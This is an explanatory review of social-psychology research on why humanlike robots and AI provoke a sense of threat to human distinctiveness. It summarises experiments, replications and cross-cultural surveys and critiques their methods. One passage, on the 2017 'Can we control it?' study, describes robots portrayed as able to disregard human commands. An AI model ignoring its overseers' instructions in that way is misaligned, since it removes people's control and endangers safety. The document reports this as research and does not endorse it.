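# Human distinctiveness threat and the backlash against humanlike AI

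## Why might a humanlike machine threaten people's sense of being human?

Social psychologists proposed the human distinctiveness threat hypothesis to explain why many people dislike or oppose machines that resemble humans. According to the hypothesis, people see humanity as a group they belong to, and they want that group to stay recognisably different from everything outside it. A machine that looks, talks or reasons like a person makes the difference harder to see, and people may resent that even when the machine works well and harms nobody. Researchers first framed the idea around robots. Simpler competing explanations include fear for jobs and revulsion at a face that looks slightly wrong.

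Frédéric Kaplan, then at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, put forward an early version of this argument in a 2004 paper, *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* Blair's article for the Goethe-Institut, *Why are humans scared of robots?*, quotes him as writing of Westerners that "we think of ourselves by analogy with the way machines work", and yet "technological progress challenges our specificity". *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the analogy with the pump, whose invention gave people a way to understand the heart. But machines also keep taking over tasks that only humans could do before. In Kaplan's account, this is why new machines both fascinate and frighten Westerners.

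People who have come to see the mind as a kind of calculating engine have more reason to feel diminished by a better one. Nobody feels diminished by a crane that lifts more than a person can, because few people define themselves by their ability to lift.

*Blurring human-machine distinctions*, the 2016 paper in which Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten turned the idea into a testable hypothesis, repeats Kaplan's chess illustration. Once a machine can play chess, people stop counting chess as a typically human skill and have to redefine what a human is without it. Some players did feel this as a matter of pride in their species. Garry Kasparov told reporters that he had to take on the computer Deep Blue "in order to protect the human race", according to the Los Angeles Times article *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* However, one champion's remark to the press is weak evidence of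 how anyone else felt.

The chess example is also hard to use as an explanation for a backlash. People stopped treating chess as a mark of humanity and went on playing it. If they can always redefine what makes humans distinctive, they have no need to fight a machine that meets the old definition. Kaplan's observation can explain hostility only if redefining humanity hurts, or if people eventually run out of traits to claim as uniquely human.

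Kaplan's abstract describes a "preliminary exploration" of aspects of Japanese culture, together with a survey of the main Western myths and novels about artificial beings. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues summarise his conclusions in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*. In Western stories, especially Mary Shelley's novel, making a creature that is part human and part technology is itself a transgression. Kaplan argued that Japan has no such taboo, that the difference between natural and artificial is less crucial there, and that machines "do not seem to affect human specificity". He was interpreting culture and ran no experiment, and stories are weak evidence of how a particular person will react to a robot.

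MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, place the argument in a longer history, using the historian Bruce Mazlish's list of four lines that Western thinkers once drew around humanity. Copernicus took the Earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, Freud cast doubt on the mind's control of itself, and intelligent machines are now blurring the line between the mental and the mechanical. MacDorman and colleagues ask how much room a perfect human replica would leave for a sense of human specialness. The question is fair, but that sense evidently survived Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, since robots can still threaten it.

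### Groups and their boundaries

To explain why an individual would mind on behalf of humanity, Ferrari and colleagues combined Kaplan's idea with social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to account for conflict between human groups. According to this theory, people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to be distinct and well regarded.

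People understand their own group through its differences from others, which psychologists call reflective distinctiveness. A Canadian, for example, knows much of what she knows about being Canadian by contrast with the United States. Distinctiveness threat is the sense that another group has become so similar to one's own that the boundary between them is blurred. A Canadian abroad whom everyone takes for an American might feel this threat and sew a maple leaf on her backpack. Psychologists call such an effort to restore a difference reactive distinctiveness.

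Ferrari and colleagues applied this idea to machines. Earlier research had shown that people spontaneously compare humans with machines when they try to say what is essentially human, so robots can serve as the other group. Ferrari and colleagues reasoned that the more a robot resembles a human, the more it blurs the boundary between the two groups, and that people would see this as damaging to humans as a group and to human identity. They therefore predicted that people would worry most about androids, which imitate a real person's body. Humanoids, which have a human shape but are visibly machines, would worry them less, and mechanical robots with no human likeness would worry them least. They tested this prediction with photographs.

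Ferrari and colleagues also singled out androids because an android can pass as human. Groups tend to be harsh with impostors. In one study they cite, gay participants judged that a straight person who claimed to be gay was blurring a boundary that mattered to them. An undetected android would blur the boundary of humanity in a similar way, by adding to the number of those who can appear human and diluting what being human means.

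The analogy is loose in places. An impostor chooses to deceive, and Ferrari and colleagues concede that a robot may not choose to pass as anything. Human groups also compete for status and can look down on one another, which the robots in the 2016 photographs could not do. Chess is also something a machine does, whereas Ferrari and colleagues asked about how machines look. Even if androids' faces trouble people, a chess program or a faceless chatbot may not.

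### One receptionist, several worries

Suppose a hotel replaces a front desk clerk with an android, and the night clerk worries about being next. This worry is an example of realistic threat, a perceived danger to a group's jobs, resources, safety or control. A touch screen that replaced the clerk would provoke the same worry.

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in 1970. People warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a near-human figure seems eerie. For example, a person might shiver because an android's eyelids close slightly too slowly.

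Another guest chats happily with the receptionist for ten minutes, learns afterwards that it was a machine, and wonders what is left that only people can do. She feels distinctiveness threat, even though her own job is safe and she saw nothing wrong with the machine's face.

If the engineers gave the android better eyelids, the shiver would go away. That wouldn't help the night clerk, and it would give more guests the same experience as the woman who went upstairs.

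In practice these reactions overlap, and so do the labels for them. In a 2016 paper on robots and perceived threat, Yogeeswaran et al. contrast realistic threat with identity threat, which is broader than distinctiveness threat because it also includes the sense that another group challenges the values or beliefs of one's own. The unease known as the uncanny valley has no agreed cause, and the paper lists several rival explanations, from the workings of the brain to the fear of death.

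Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, came close to carrying out the engineers' improvement. They showed each of 200 Americans and 193 Japanese one picture of either Kuri, a home robot with little human likeness, Nadine, an android whose designer had modelled it on herself, or the designer. They labelled the designer's photograph as a human for some participants and as a robot for others. Participants rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel during an interaction, and the researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

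| Picture | Mean comfort, Americans | Mean comfort, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, labelled a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Same woman, labelled a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Americans were more at ease with the flawless "robot" than with Nadine, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. But the flawless robot's face was a real woman's, and the robot label alone lowered its score by 3.7 points. Defects in the eyelids or skin therefore cannot explain the drop, and a general dislike of robots cannot explain all of it, since Kuri scored two points higher. Something about a machine that nobody could tell from a person bothered these people. Distinctiveness threat is one possible explanation, but so is a simple dislike of deception, and the ratings measured personal unease, not perceived harm to humans as a group.

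Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to machines divide mind into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner traced the eeriness of humanlike robots to people's sense that the robots have experience. In their study, as Blair describes it, some participants saw a robot with its wiring exposed and others saw it with a humanlike face. Those who saw the face thought the robot more likely to have feelings and found it more unnerving. A human described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear disturbed people in much the same way.

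The Kaspar result is compatible with distinctiveness threat. If people regard feeling as uniquely human, a robot that seems to feel blurs the line between humans and machines. The unfeeling human is harder to explain this way, since no outside group is becoming more like humans. A theory about minds in the wrong bodies explains both cases more easily. It therefore matters whether people are threatened by a robot's apparent mind or by its appearance, and Ferrari and colleagues measured both in 2016.

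### Is the worry a Western one?

Kaplan's claim about Japan conflicts with the social-psychological account of the threat. He traces the threat to a Western habit of thought, whereas social identity theory isn't limited to Western cultures. On that theory, Japanese people should also want the human group to stay distinct, though they might draw its boundary somewhere else.

The cultural case usually starts from religion. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit objects, and Mori suggested that robots, like people, might realise a Buddha-nature. MacDorman and colleagues infer from such traditions that an android double would not threaten a Japanese sense of self as it would a Judeo-Christian one. But they also report that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, while none admitted to believing in it. Sabanovic (2014) counts Kaplan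 among the scholars who use culture to explain the positive popular image of robots in Japan. That image may well be real, and according to *No Place for Robots* it goes back to the 1920s, but it need not match what people say when a researcher asks about their own worries.

Syrdal and colleagues put open questions to 335 people in Britain and Japan, beginning with how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread in society. In Britain 51.5% of answers contained nothing negative, against 29.4% in Japan, the opposite of what one would expect from Kaplan. Harm to human minds and social life came up in 37.8% of Japanese answers and 13.1% of British ones. That category covers the meaning of humanity as well as laziness and unemployment, so the Japanese figure mixes distinctiveness threat with realistic threat.

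Answers to a further question, about tasks that robots should not perform, gave Kaplan some support. Of the British answers, 70.8% named tasks that call for human qualities, such as caring, teaching or making decisions, compared with 40.8% of the Japanese answers. Japanese respondents were more likely to rule out things like crime and war. The British pattern looks much like reactive distinctiveness, with robots welcome as long as some work is reserved for humans. But Syrdal and colleagues point out that the British may have meant that robots could not do these tasks, which, unlike saying they should not, would not defend a boundary.

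The samples were also skewed. The researchers recruited British respondents through people who had already taken part in robot experiments, and through those people's acquaintances, which may have made the group more favourable to robots. Most of the Japanese respondents were students who filled in the survey after a lecture. Three members of the same team, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, later ran an online survey with a purpose-built questionnaire. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* reports the opposite result, with the British more negative than the Japanese, so the British comparison settles very little.

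Comparisons with the United States are somewhat more consistent, and they mostly contradict the stereotype. Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries and found that Americans had the most positive attitude to robots, while the Japanese had particular concerns about the emotional side of interacting with them. About half the respondents came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample did not represent any country's population. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, then showed people both androids and conventional robots, and Americans on average liked the robots more than the Japanese did.

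MacDorman and colleagues tried to measure attitudes that people might not admit to. They gave academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words and images when, say, "robot" and "pleasant" share a key. Although the Osaka staff had far more experience of robots, both groups linked pleasant words more readily to humans than to robots, by about the same margin. Both also linked weapons more readily to robots than to humans, the Americans somewhat more so. Academic staff are an unusual sample, and the test picks up associations from the surrounding culture as well as personal attitudes, but nothing in the results suggests that Japanese people are more at ease with robots than Americans are.

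The most direct evidence against Kaplan comes from a Japanese study cited by Ferrari and colleagues. Hiroko Kamide and others showed 900 Japanese people videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations and collected their comments. Contrary to what Kaplan's account predicts, many of the comments expressed a fear that such robots would threaten human relations, human identity and humanity in general.

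The remaining difference between American and Japanese participants is one of degree. In the experiment with the designer's photograph, Japanese participants' comfort also fell as robots became more humanlike, from 6.97 for Kuri to 5.19 for Nadine, but the effect of the robot's type was about twice as large among Americans. Castelo and Sarvary state in their abstract that human likeness lowers comfort among Americans but not among Japanese participants. That describes their first experiment, in which only 143 Japanese people took part and answered in English, but not their second, in which more Japanese people took part and answered in Japanese.

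In a third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary had participants read about Pepper, a customer-service robot described as either able or unable to understand and express emotions. Its body was the same in both cases. Emotional ability lowered American comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised Japanese comfort from 5.02 to 5.64, though the rise was statistically significant only after adjusting for age and gender. The Japanese participants were also more willing to say that robots have souls, with a mean of 2.93 on an 11-point scale against 0.71 for the Americans. This is the best support for Kaplan's argument, since it suggests that people in Japan see feeling as less exclusively human. But Castelo and Sarvary inferred the threat to human uniqueness from participants' comfort and did not ask about it directly.

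With chatbots, the expected contrast disappears or even reverses. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some used a version with a human name, a human emoji, a casual tone and uneven reply times. Japanese users given this version without added warmth reported less trust, less wish to use the AI again and less sense of it as a friend than those given the plainest version. Brazilians tended to respond to humanlike design in the opposite way. The researchers treat the country results as exploratory, with about 100 people in each group. Even the most humanlike version did not significantly raise Japanese ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was, so a blurred boundary is an unlikely cause of the lower trust. The researchers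 suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity, an explanation closer to the uncanny valley.

In their preliminary study of 1,100 people in ten countries, 76.2% of participants said after a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot that they would prefer a more humanlike one. This poses a problem for the hypothesis in Western and non-Western countries alike, because people who felt their humanity was under threat would be unlikely to want that. However, the question was about the user's own next conversation, mostly on everyday topics such as food, and a person can enjoy talking to a humanlike machine while thinking that such machines are bad for humans as a group.

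## What did the 2016 robot experiments show?

Ferrari and colleagues expected androids to worry people most and mechanical robots least. They ran two studies. The first mainly tested this ranking, and the second tested whether a blurred boundary between humans and robots explains it.

Ferrari and colleagues based their second study's questions on a comparison of androids with impostors. *Why minority group members resent impostors* (Warner, Hornsey and Jetten, 2006) defines an impostor as someone who publicly claims an identity while hiding a failure to meet its key criteria, such as a self-declared vegetarian who eats meat in private. If enough vegetarians do this, a host can no longer tell from the word what to cook. To measure whether robots blur the boundary of humanity in the same way, Ferrari and colleagues adapted questions from Warner and colleagues' work.

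### Study 1: one robot each

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 182 Italians by email and on Facebook. About half were women, and the average age was 28. Each participant saw photographs of one robot, which was mechanical, humanoid or android. The mechanical robots were a four-legged explorer that had worked at the Fukushima nuclear plant, a snake robot and a heavy wheeled robot. The humanoids all came from Japanese developers, and the androids included a double of the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In a pilot, 24 people had rated how much the robots reminded them of a human figure on a scale from 1 to 7. The mechanical robots scored 1.10, the humanoids 3.76 and the androids 6.51.

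Participants then rated how much they agreed with four statements about the robot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral: that it seems to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that people could easily use it for evil, and that it will soon control humans. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score for damage to humans and their identity. Androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The android score was significantly higher than each of the others, but the difference between humanoids and mechanical robots was not statistically significant.

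This order fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show what about the androids worried people. To investigate, Ferrari and colleagues used mediation analysis, which checks whether one variable's effect on another appears to run through a third, in this case how humanlike each participant found the robot. They numbered the robot types 0, 1 and 2. Each step up in type raised the human-likeness rating by 1.84 points. With robot type held constant, each extra point of human likeness was associated with 0.39 more points of damage. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect effect, about 0.71 points of damage per step.

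The researchers recalculated this indirect effect on 5,000 random resamples of their data to see how much it could vary by chance. The 95% interval ran from 0.32 to 1.2, which excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant. The total effect of robot type was only 0.51 per step. Because the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, the direct effect of robot type is about −0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. After accounting for how human the robot looked to each participant, the researchers found no detectable effect of whether it was an android or a snake.

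The researchers chose the photographs to differ in human likeness, so the link between robot type and human likeness was bound to be strong. The 0.39 is more informative. If two people both saw the Philip K. Dick android and one rated it two points more humanlike, that person would on average also rate its damage about 0.8 points higher. But one of the three human-likeness statements was that the robot looks *too much* like a human. People who were already uneasy about the robot had a reason to agree, so part of the link between human likeness and damage may exist because both ratings measure unease.

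The researchers ran the same kind of analysis on two other possible explanations, experience and traits that people regard as typical of human nature, such as being impulsive or sympathetic. Androids scored highest on both, but neither accounted for the damage scores. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that appearance was responsible and an apparent mind was not. However, even the androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7 for experience. Most people who looked at the photographs doubted that the machine could feel pain or joy, and a belief that few people hold can't explain much. The researchers report no mediation test for agency, on which androids averaged 3.17.

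### Study 2: asking about the boundary

Study 2 added three questions about the human-machine boundary, which Study 1 had not asked about. Fifty-one psychology students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, looked at pictures of twelve robots, four of each type. They rated each type in turn on whether it blurred the boundaries between human beings and machines, made the differences seem increasingly flimsy, and left them wondering what the differences are. Androids averaged 4.47 on these questions, humanoids 2.72 and mechanical robots 1.73. Damage scores, from the same four statements as before, were 4.16, 3.08 and 2.78 respectively.

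Most of the increase in damage came between humanoids and androids. From mechanical robots to humanoids, blurring rose by a full point and damage by only 0.3. From humanoids to androids, blurring rose by 1.75 points and damage by 1.08, about twice as much damage per point of blurring. This pattern fits Ferrari and colleagues' argument that people mind only "too much" similarity.

The researchers then tested whether blurring could account for the differences in damage scores. Robot type on its own had a strong effect on damage, with an F value of 55.5. F compares the variation between robot types with the variation left over, so a larger value means a clearer difference. When the researchers added blurring to the model, it had a significant effect of its own, and the F value for robot type dropped to 14.8. Blurring therefore accounted for part of the difference in damage, but robot type still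 mattered. The drop doesn't show how large that part was, because F values don't convert into shares of an effect.

### Problems with the damage score

In Study 1, participants who saw an android mildly disagreed, on average, that it does damage (a mean of 3.23, below the midpoint of 4), though they disagreed less than those who saw a mechanical robot. This contradicts Ferrari and colleagues' statement that participants on average judged the introduction of androids to have a negative impact on humans. The mean of 4.16 in Study 2 is above the midpoint, but with 51 students it is too close to 4 to distinguish from neutrality. Some people may still have been worried, since answers in Study 1 varied enough (a standard deviation of 1.51) that a fair number of participants probably scored above 4. But the finding that androids look worse than other robots is weaker than a finding that people see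 androids as a threat.

Two of the four statements, about use for evil and control of humans, describe realistic threats. A person could agree with both without caring about what makes humans special. An android can fool people better than a snake robot can, so it is reasonable to think a swindler would find it more useful. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale mixes different fears, but add that the answers were highly correlated and that each statement showed a similar pattern.

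The two statements about human existence and human relations would have produced much the same ranking on their own. But participants also thought androids were more likely to take control of humans, and a humanlike face does not obviously make a machine better at that. Perhaps participants formed a bad impression of androids and expressed it on every question, which would explain the uniform pattern at least as well as a specific worry about identity.

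A general bad impression of androids would also undermine the mediation result. The researchers controlled which robots people saw, but they only measured perceived blurring of the human-machine boundary and perceived damage, both in the same questionnaire. People may think androids are harmful because androids blur that boundary, or they may already dislike androids and so agree with any unfavourable statement about them, including that they blur it. Either explanation would produce the same correlations. To separate them, a researcher would have to change people's sense of the boundary without changing the robot. For instance, half the participants could first read about the remaining differences between humans and machines, and the researcher could check whether they give lower damage scores than the other half.

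Before seeing the robots, the students in Study 2 filled in a scale of humanity esteem, which measures how highly a person values humanity. If people are worried on behalf of humanity as a group, those who value it most should react most strongly. According to a footnote, humanity esteem did not change any of the findings. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. In a sample of 51, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant, and links between attitudes are often weaker than that. Also, social identity theory is about self-image, and a person can think well of humanity even if being human matters little to her self-image.

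### The Dutch replication

In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with groups of 55, 60 and 67 students at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They kept the questions about appearance, blurring and damage from the Italian studies. Each student rated twelve robots one at a time, and the third group saw new pictures that showed every robot's whole body. The table gives the mean damage scores from all five studies.

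| Study | Participants | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Study 1 | 182 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Italy, Study 2 | 51 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Netherlands, Study 1 | 55 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Netherlands, Study 2 | 60 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Netherlands, Study 3 | 67 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

The ranking of robot types was the same in every study, but the size of the gap varied. Androids scored 1.04 points higher than mechanical robots in the Italian study where each person saw a single robot, 1.38 points higher in the other Italian study, and more than 2 points higher in all the Dutch ones. Ferrari and colleagues see an advantage in having everyone rate every type, since this controls for differences between individuals. But a student who rates a wheeled robot and then the Philip K. Dick android can easily guess what the researchers are testing, and may exaggerate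 the contrast. This design also differs from life outside the laboratory, where people usually meet one machine at a time.

The study with the smallest gap also had older participants and almost as many men as women, while the other four had mostly young women. In the more balanced study, women gave the robots higher damage scores than men did (2.91 versus 2.44).

Müller and colleagues used a form of mediation analysis that estimates the size of the effect through blurring, which the F values from Trento could not show. In their first study, androids scored 2.10 points higher on damage than mechanical robots, and the estimated effect through blurring was 2.11. Their other two studies gave similar results. A blurred boundary therefore accounted for practically all of the difference among the Dutch participants and part of it among the Italian students. The pattern is unlikely to be due to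 chance. But these researchers also measured blurring and damage together, so their results don't establish which came first.

The results on mind attribution were less consistent. Müller and colleagues tested whether agency and experience helped explain why some robots blur the boundary more than others. In their second study, only one of six comparisons suggested this, for agency, and they concede that the result could be due to chance. In the third study, three of six did. Agency helped explain the difference in both comparisons that involved androids, and experience helped explain the difference between androids and mechanical robots. Appearance mattered far more. When each factor was tested separately, appearance accounted for about 3.7 points of the difference in blurring between mechanical robots and androids, compared with 0.9 for experience and 0.5 for agency.

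The correlations between agency and damage also changed from the second study to the third. They were significant for humanoids in both, but for mechanical robots only in the second and for androids only in the third. Müller and colleagues suggest that the new pictures made a difference, that the samples were too small, or that participants could not imagine a mind in a robot they saw only in a picture.

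The difficulty of imagining a mind seems the most important of these. A photograph shows much of what a robot looks like but almost nothing of what it can think or feel, so photographs are better suited to testing the effect of appearance than of mind. By contrast, a written description of Pepper's emotional abilities was enough to lower Americans' comfort. The 2016 conclusion that appearance matters and mind doesn't can be relied on only for pictures, and perhaps not even for those after the third Dutch study.

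### Eeriness or identity

Androids should rank worst under both the uncanny valley account and the distinctiveness hypothesis, so their ranking can't show whether eeriness or distinctiveness threat is responsible. Humanoids are more useful for this because they should do better than mechanical robots on Mori's account but worse on the distinctiveness hypothesis. They did worse in all five studies, although the difference wasn't significant in the first Italian one. This is only modest support for the distinctiveness hypothesis, because Mori was writing about affinity and the questionnaire was about damage. A perfect replica, which none of the five studies included, would be a better test because it should blur the boundary between humans and machines more than any other robot without causing eeriness.

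The two accounts may also overlap. A robot could feel eerie *because* it challenges the division between humans and machines. If so, people who believe most firmly in that division should find androids the eeriest. MacDorman and Entezari (2015) tested this in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*. At least 489 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest answered questionnaires on nine traits, including how sharply they separated humans from robots. They then watched videos of a robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid, three androids and a racehorse trainer giving an interview. Those who separated humans from robots more sharply found the androids eerier (a correlation of .28, or about 8% of the variation) and less warm (−.37, or about 14%).

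Müller and colleagues cite this result backwards, as if people who saw robots and humans as similar had found androids eerier. MacDorman and Entezari found that androids were eerier to people who saw robots and humans as different. The distinctiveness hypothesis predicts this, since a blurred boundary should disturb people who believe in the boundary. Their result also helps interpret the missing effect of humanity esteem. If esteem had a true correlation of .28 with the students' reactions to androids, a study of 51 students would still fail to detect it about half the time.

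Squeamishness predicted eeriness somewhat better than belief in human uniqueness did. Students who said it would bother them to touch a dead body, or to see a human hand in a jar, tended to find the androids eerier, with a correlation of .34. When MacDorman and Entezari put five of the traits into one statistical model, squeamishness was still directly linked to eeriness, but the direct link from belief in human uniqueness was no longer significant. That belief was still directly linked to lower warmth. The researchers suspect that evolved fear and disgust drive the eerie feeling, and that learned ideas about what humans are have more to do with the lower warmth. If they are right, distinctiveness threat explains the lower warmth better than it explains the eeriness.

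The evidence for this division is only correlational. The researchers did not vary the robots systematically, and two of the three androids had open skulls with wires showing, so hardly anyone could have mistaken them for people. Burleigh (2015), in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, objects that group-level analysis may hide how differently individuals respond. In *Motivational and cognitive underpinnings of fear of social robots*, Paladino, Vaes and Jetten (2021), two of whom were among the 2016 researchers, discuss both the threat to human identity and the possibility that androids disturb people because very humanlike machines require more complex mental processing.

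### Photographs and markers

Ferrari and colleagues say the most obvious limit of their work is that it used photographs, and meeting an android may be different from seeing a picture of one. They cite a study in which 24 people interacted with an android called Geminoid HI-1, and 45 of the 70 comments included some positive feeling. Another limit is that all the participants in the 2016 studies were Italian, though the researchers point out that Japanese participants had also judged androids more threatening than humanoids.

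Ferrari and colleagues advise roboticists to keep robots recognisably different from people. They doubt that a marker such as a tattoo or special clothing would be enough, even though an android wearing one could no longer pass as human. A marked android would still combine a human body with a machine's workings, and they cite research suggesting that such mixtures cause discomfort and fear because they invite competing interpretations.

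That reasoning comes from the uncanny valley literature, and it fits poorly with the impostor comparison. If people resent androids as impostors, a reliable marker should reassure them. If they still worry about an android with a tattoo on its forehead, either its likeness to humans is a threat even when it deceives nobody, or the mixture of human and machine is unpleasant for reasons that have little to do with identity. A researcher could begin to test these explanations by showing people the same android with and without the tattoo and asking separately about eeriness and damage.

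## Does the threat explain anxiety about today's AI?

The 2016 experiments on human likeness used photographs of bodies, but most of today's AI has no body. People encounter it as text, a voice or a picture. If distinctiveness threat explains anxiety about this kind of AI, something besides appearance must be able to blur the boundary between humans and machines. The obvious candidates are skill, fluent language and the ability to act without instructions.

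### Ability and autonomy in robots

Psychologists first tested ability and autonomy on machines with bodies. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of its engineer, or the humanoid NAO. Both robots gave the same answers in the same voice. Half the participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and the rest heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much robots in general pose a realistic threat and an identity threat.

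| Robot and claim in the video | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Android, robots outperform humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Humanoid, robots outperform humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android raised both threats only among people who had heard that robots outperform humans. For the robot without a humanlike body, hearing this made no significant difference to either threat. People in a pilot study rated the two robots as about equally capable, so disbelief in the second robot's abilities doesn't seem to be the reason.

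The 2016 study makes it harder to extend the hypothesis to chatbots. A chatbot that writes better than most people is closer to the capable humanoid than to the capable android, and the capable humanoid worried people no more than the ordinary one. However, the participants only heard a claim about the robots' ability at tennis and chess. Someone who watches a chatbot draft a letter of condolence sees its ability first-hand, and people associate writing with having a mind.

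Autonomy looks like a more promising explanation, because a machine doesn't need a body to have it. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots at work, presenting them as either able to disregard human commands or only able to follow them. The robots that could disobey raised both realistic and identity threat, and increased opposition to robotics research. Both threats helped account statistically for that opposition, though realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. This is unsurprising, because a machine that ignores orders is a safety problem even if it doesn't threaten anyone's idea of being human.

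### A basketball and a label

*When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can threaten identity without a body. It divided 138 people, nearly all Italian and 79% women, into four groups. Two groups watched the same nine-second video of a basketball dropping cleanly through a hoop. One was told that a professional video maker had produced it, the other that OpenAI's video generator Sora had. A third group watched an AI video in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim, and a fourth watched shaky, pixelated human footage.

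Identity threat from AI averaged 4.20 out of 7 in the groups with an AI video and 3.53 in the groups with a human one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Negative emotions were also higher (2.65 versus 1.88), but realistic threat did not differ significantly. Taken at face value, these results fit the distinctiveness hypothesis, because people who learned that a machine had made a video worried more about human uniqueness but not detectably more about jobs or safety.

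These results call for caution because the two threat scores had a correlation of .80, so participants hardly distinguished between them, and a significant effect on one score but not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The researchers also removed 37 people who failed a question about who had made the video, which may have upset the balance between the groups. If AI's ability blurs the boundary between humans and machines, a video showing an impossible basketball shot should reassure people, but errors had no detectable effect on identity threat. Participants may have been reacting to the word "AI" more than to anything the AI had done.

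Identity threat also did not predict whether people wanted to use AI. When Gabbiadini and colleagues put all the reactions into one model, only intergroup anxiety, or discomfort at the prospect of dealing with AI, was associated with lower intentions to use it. This counts against identity threat as an explanation of why people avoid AI, but less so as an explanation of why they resent it, since people can use a tool every day and still dislike what it implies about them.

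### Humanlike partners

If humanlike AI threatens people, they should be reluctant to work with it. In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth and Competence of Artificial Intelligence*, Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) tested this across six studies with a total of 1,128 people. The results depended on whether the AI was humanlike in character or in appearance.

In two studies, an AI teammate either introduced itself by name in the first person or was described in a text as an algorithm or tool. People found the named AI warmer but were no more willing to cooperate with it. In the next three studies, participants imagined a robot partner, and those who imagined a very humanlike one were more willing to cooperate, by 0.60 to 0.74 standard deviations. In two of these three studies, they were more willing even though they had given the robot a name, facial expressions and a personality,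 traits that ought to blur the boundary between humans and machines.

The last study, like the 2016 experiments, used pictures of robots. Participants were less willing to cooperate with humanlike robots (4.70 versus 5.10 out of 7), a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Human likeness lowered willingness by 0.83 points among people who scored high on identity threat, which Cui and colleagues call uniqueness threat, and made no difference among people who scored low. This fits the hypothesis well, but participants answered the threat questions after seeing the pictures, so a disturbing picture could have both raised their threat scores and lowered their willingness to cooperate.

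People may therefore accept a humanlike character more easily than a humanlike body. They may also see little difference between humans and AI without minding. *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (Pan, Xu and Ward, 2025) reports a survey of 487 people aged 13 to 19, who rated the agency and experience of humans and AI from 0 to 10. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, the gap between the ratings of humans and AI was 0.61 points smaller for agency and 0.79 points smaller for experience. Heavier users attributed more of these qualities to AI without attributing less to humans.

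In the basketball experiment, people who used ChatGPT or similar tools more often reported less identity threat (a correlation of −.24). If a blurred boundary were enough to cause anxiety, these heavy users should be among the most anxious. The samples differ, and people who feel threatened may avoid AI. Still, the contrast exposes a weakness in how researchers measure distinctiveness threat, because a teenager who agrees that AI blurs the boundary between humans and machines may be untroubled by it.

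### Three responses to a machine with human abilities

Researchers disagree about what people do when a machine acquires a human ability. *The AI effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) found that people who learn about AI advances rate distinctively human attributes, such as emotion, as more essential to being human. A person who reads that computers can now diagnose disease, for example, might decide that compassion is what really matters in a human being.

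*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a paper in the journal BMC Psychology, reports what looks like the opposite shift, in which people seemed to consider agency less essential to humans after reading that machines had it. In the first of its three experiments, 240 Chinese participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 after the high-agency text, 5.20 after the low-agency text and 5.01 with no text.

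The second experiment, with 350 people, added the questions about blurred boundaries that Ferrari and colleagues had used. Reading about highly agentic robots raised distinctiveness threat from 4.09 to 5.10 and again lowered agency ratings, by about half a standard deviation. Threat accounted for a small part of this drop, with a 95% interval that only just excluded zero. Experience ratings did not change.

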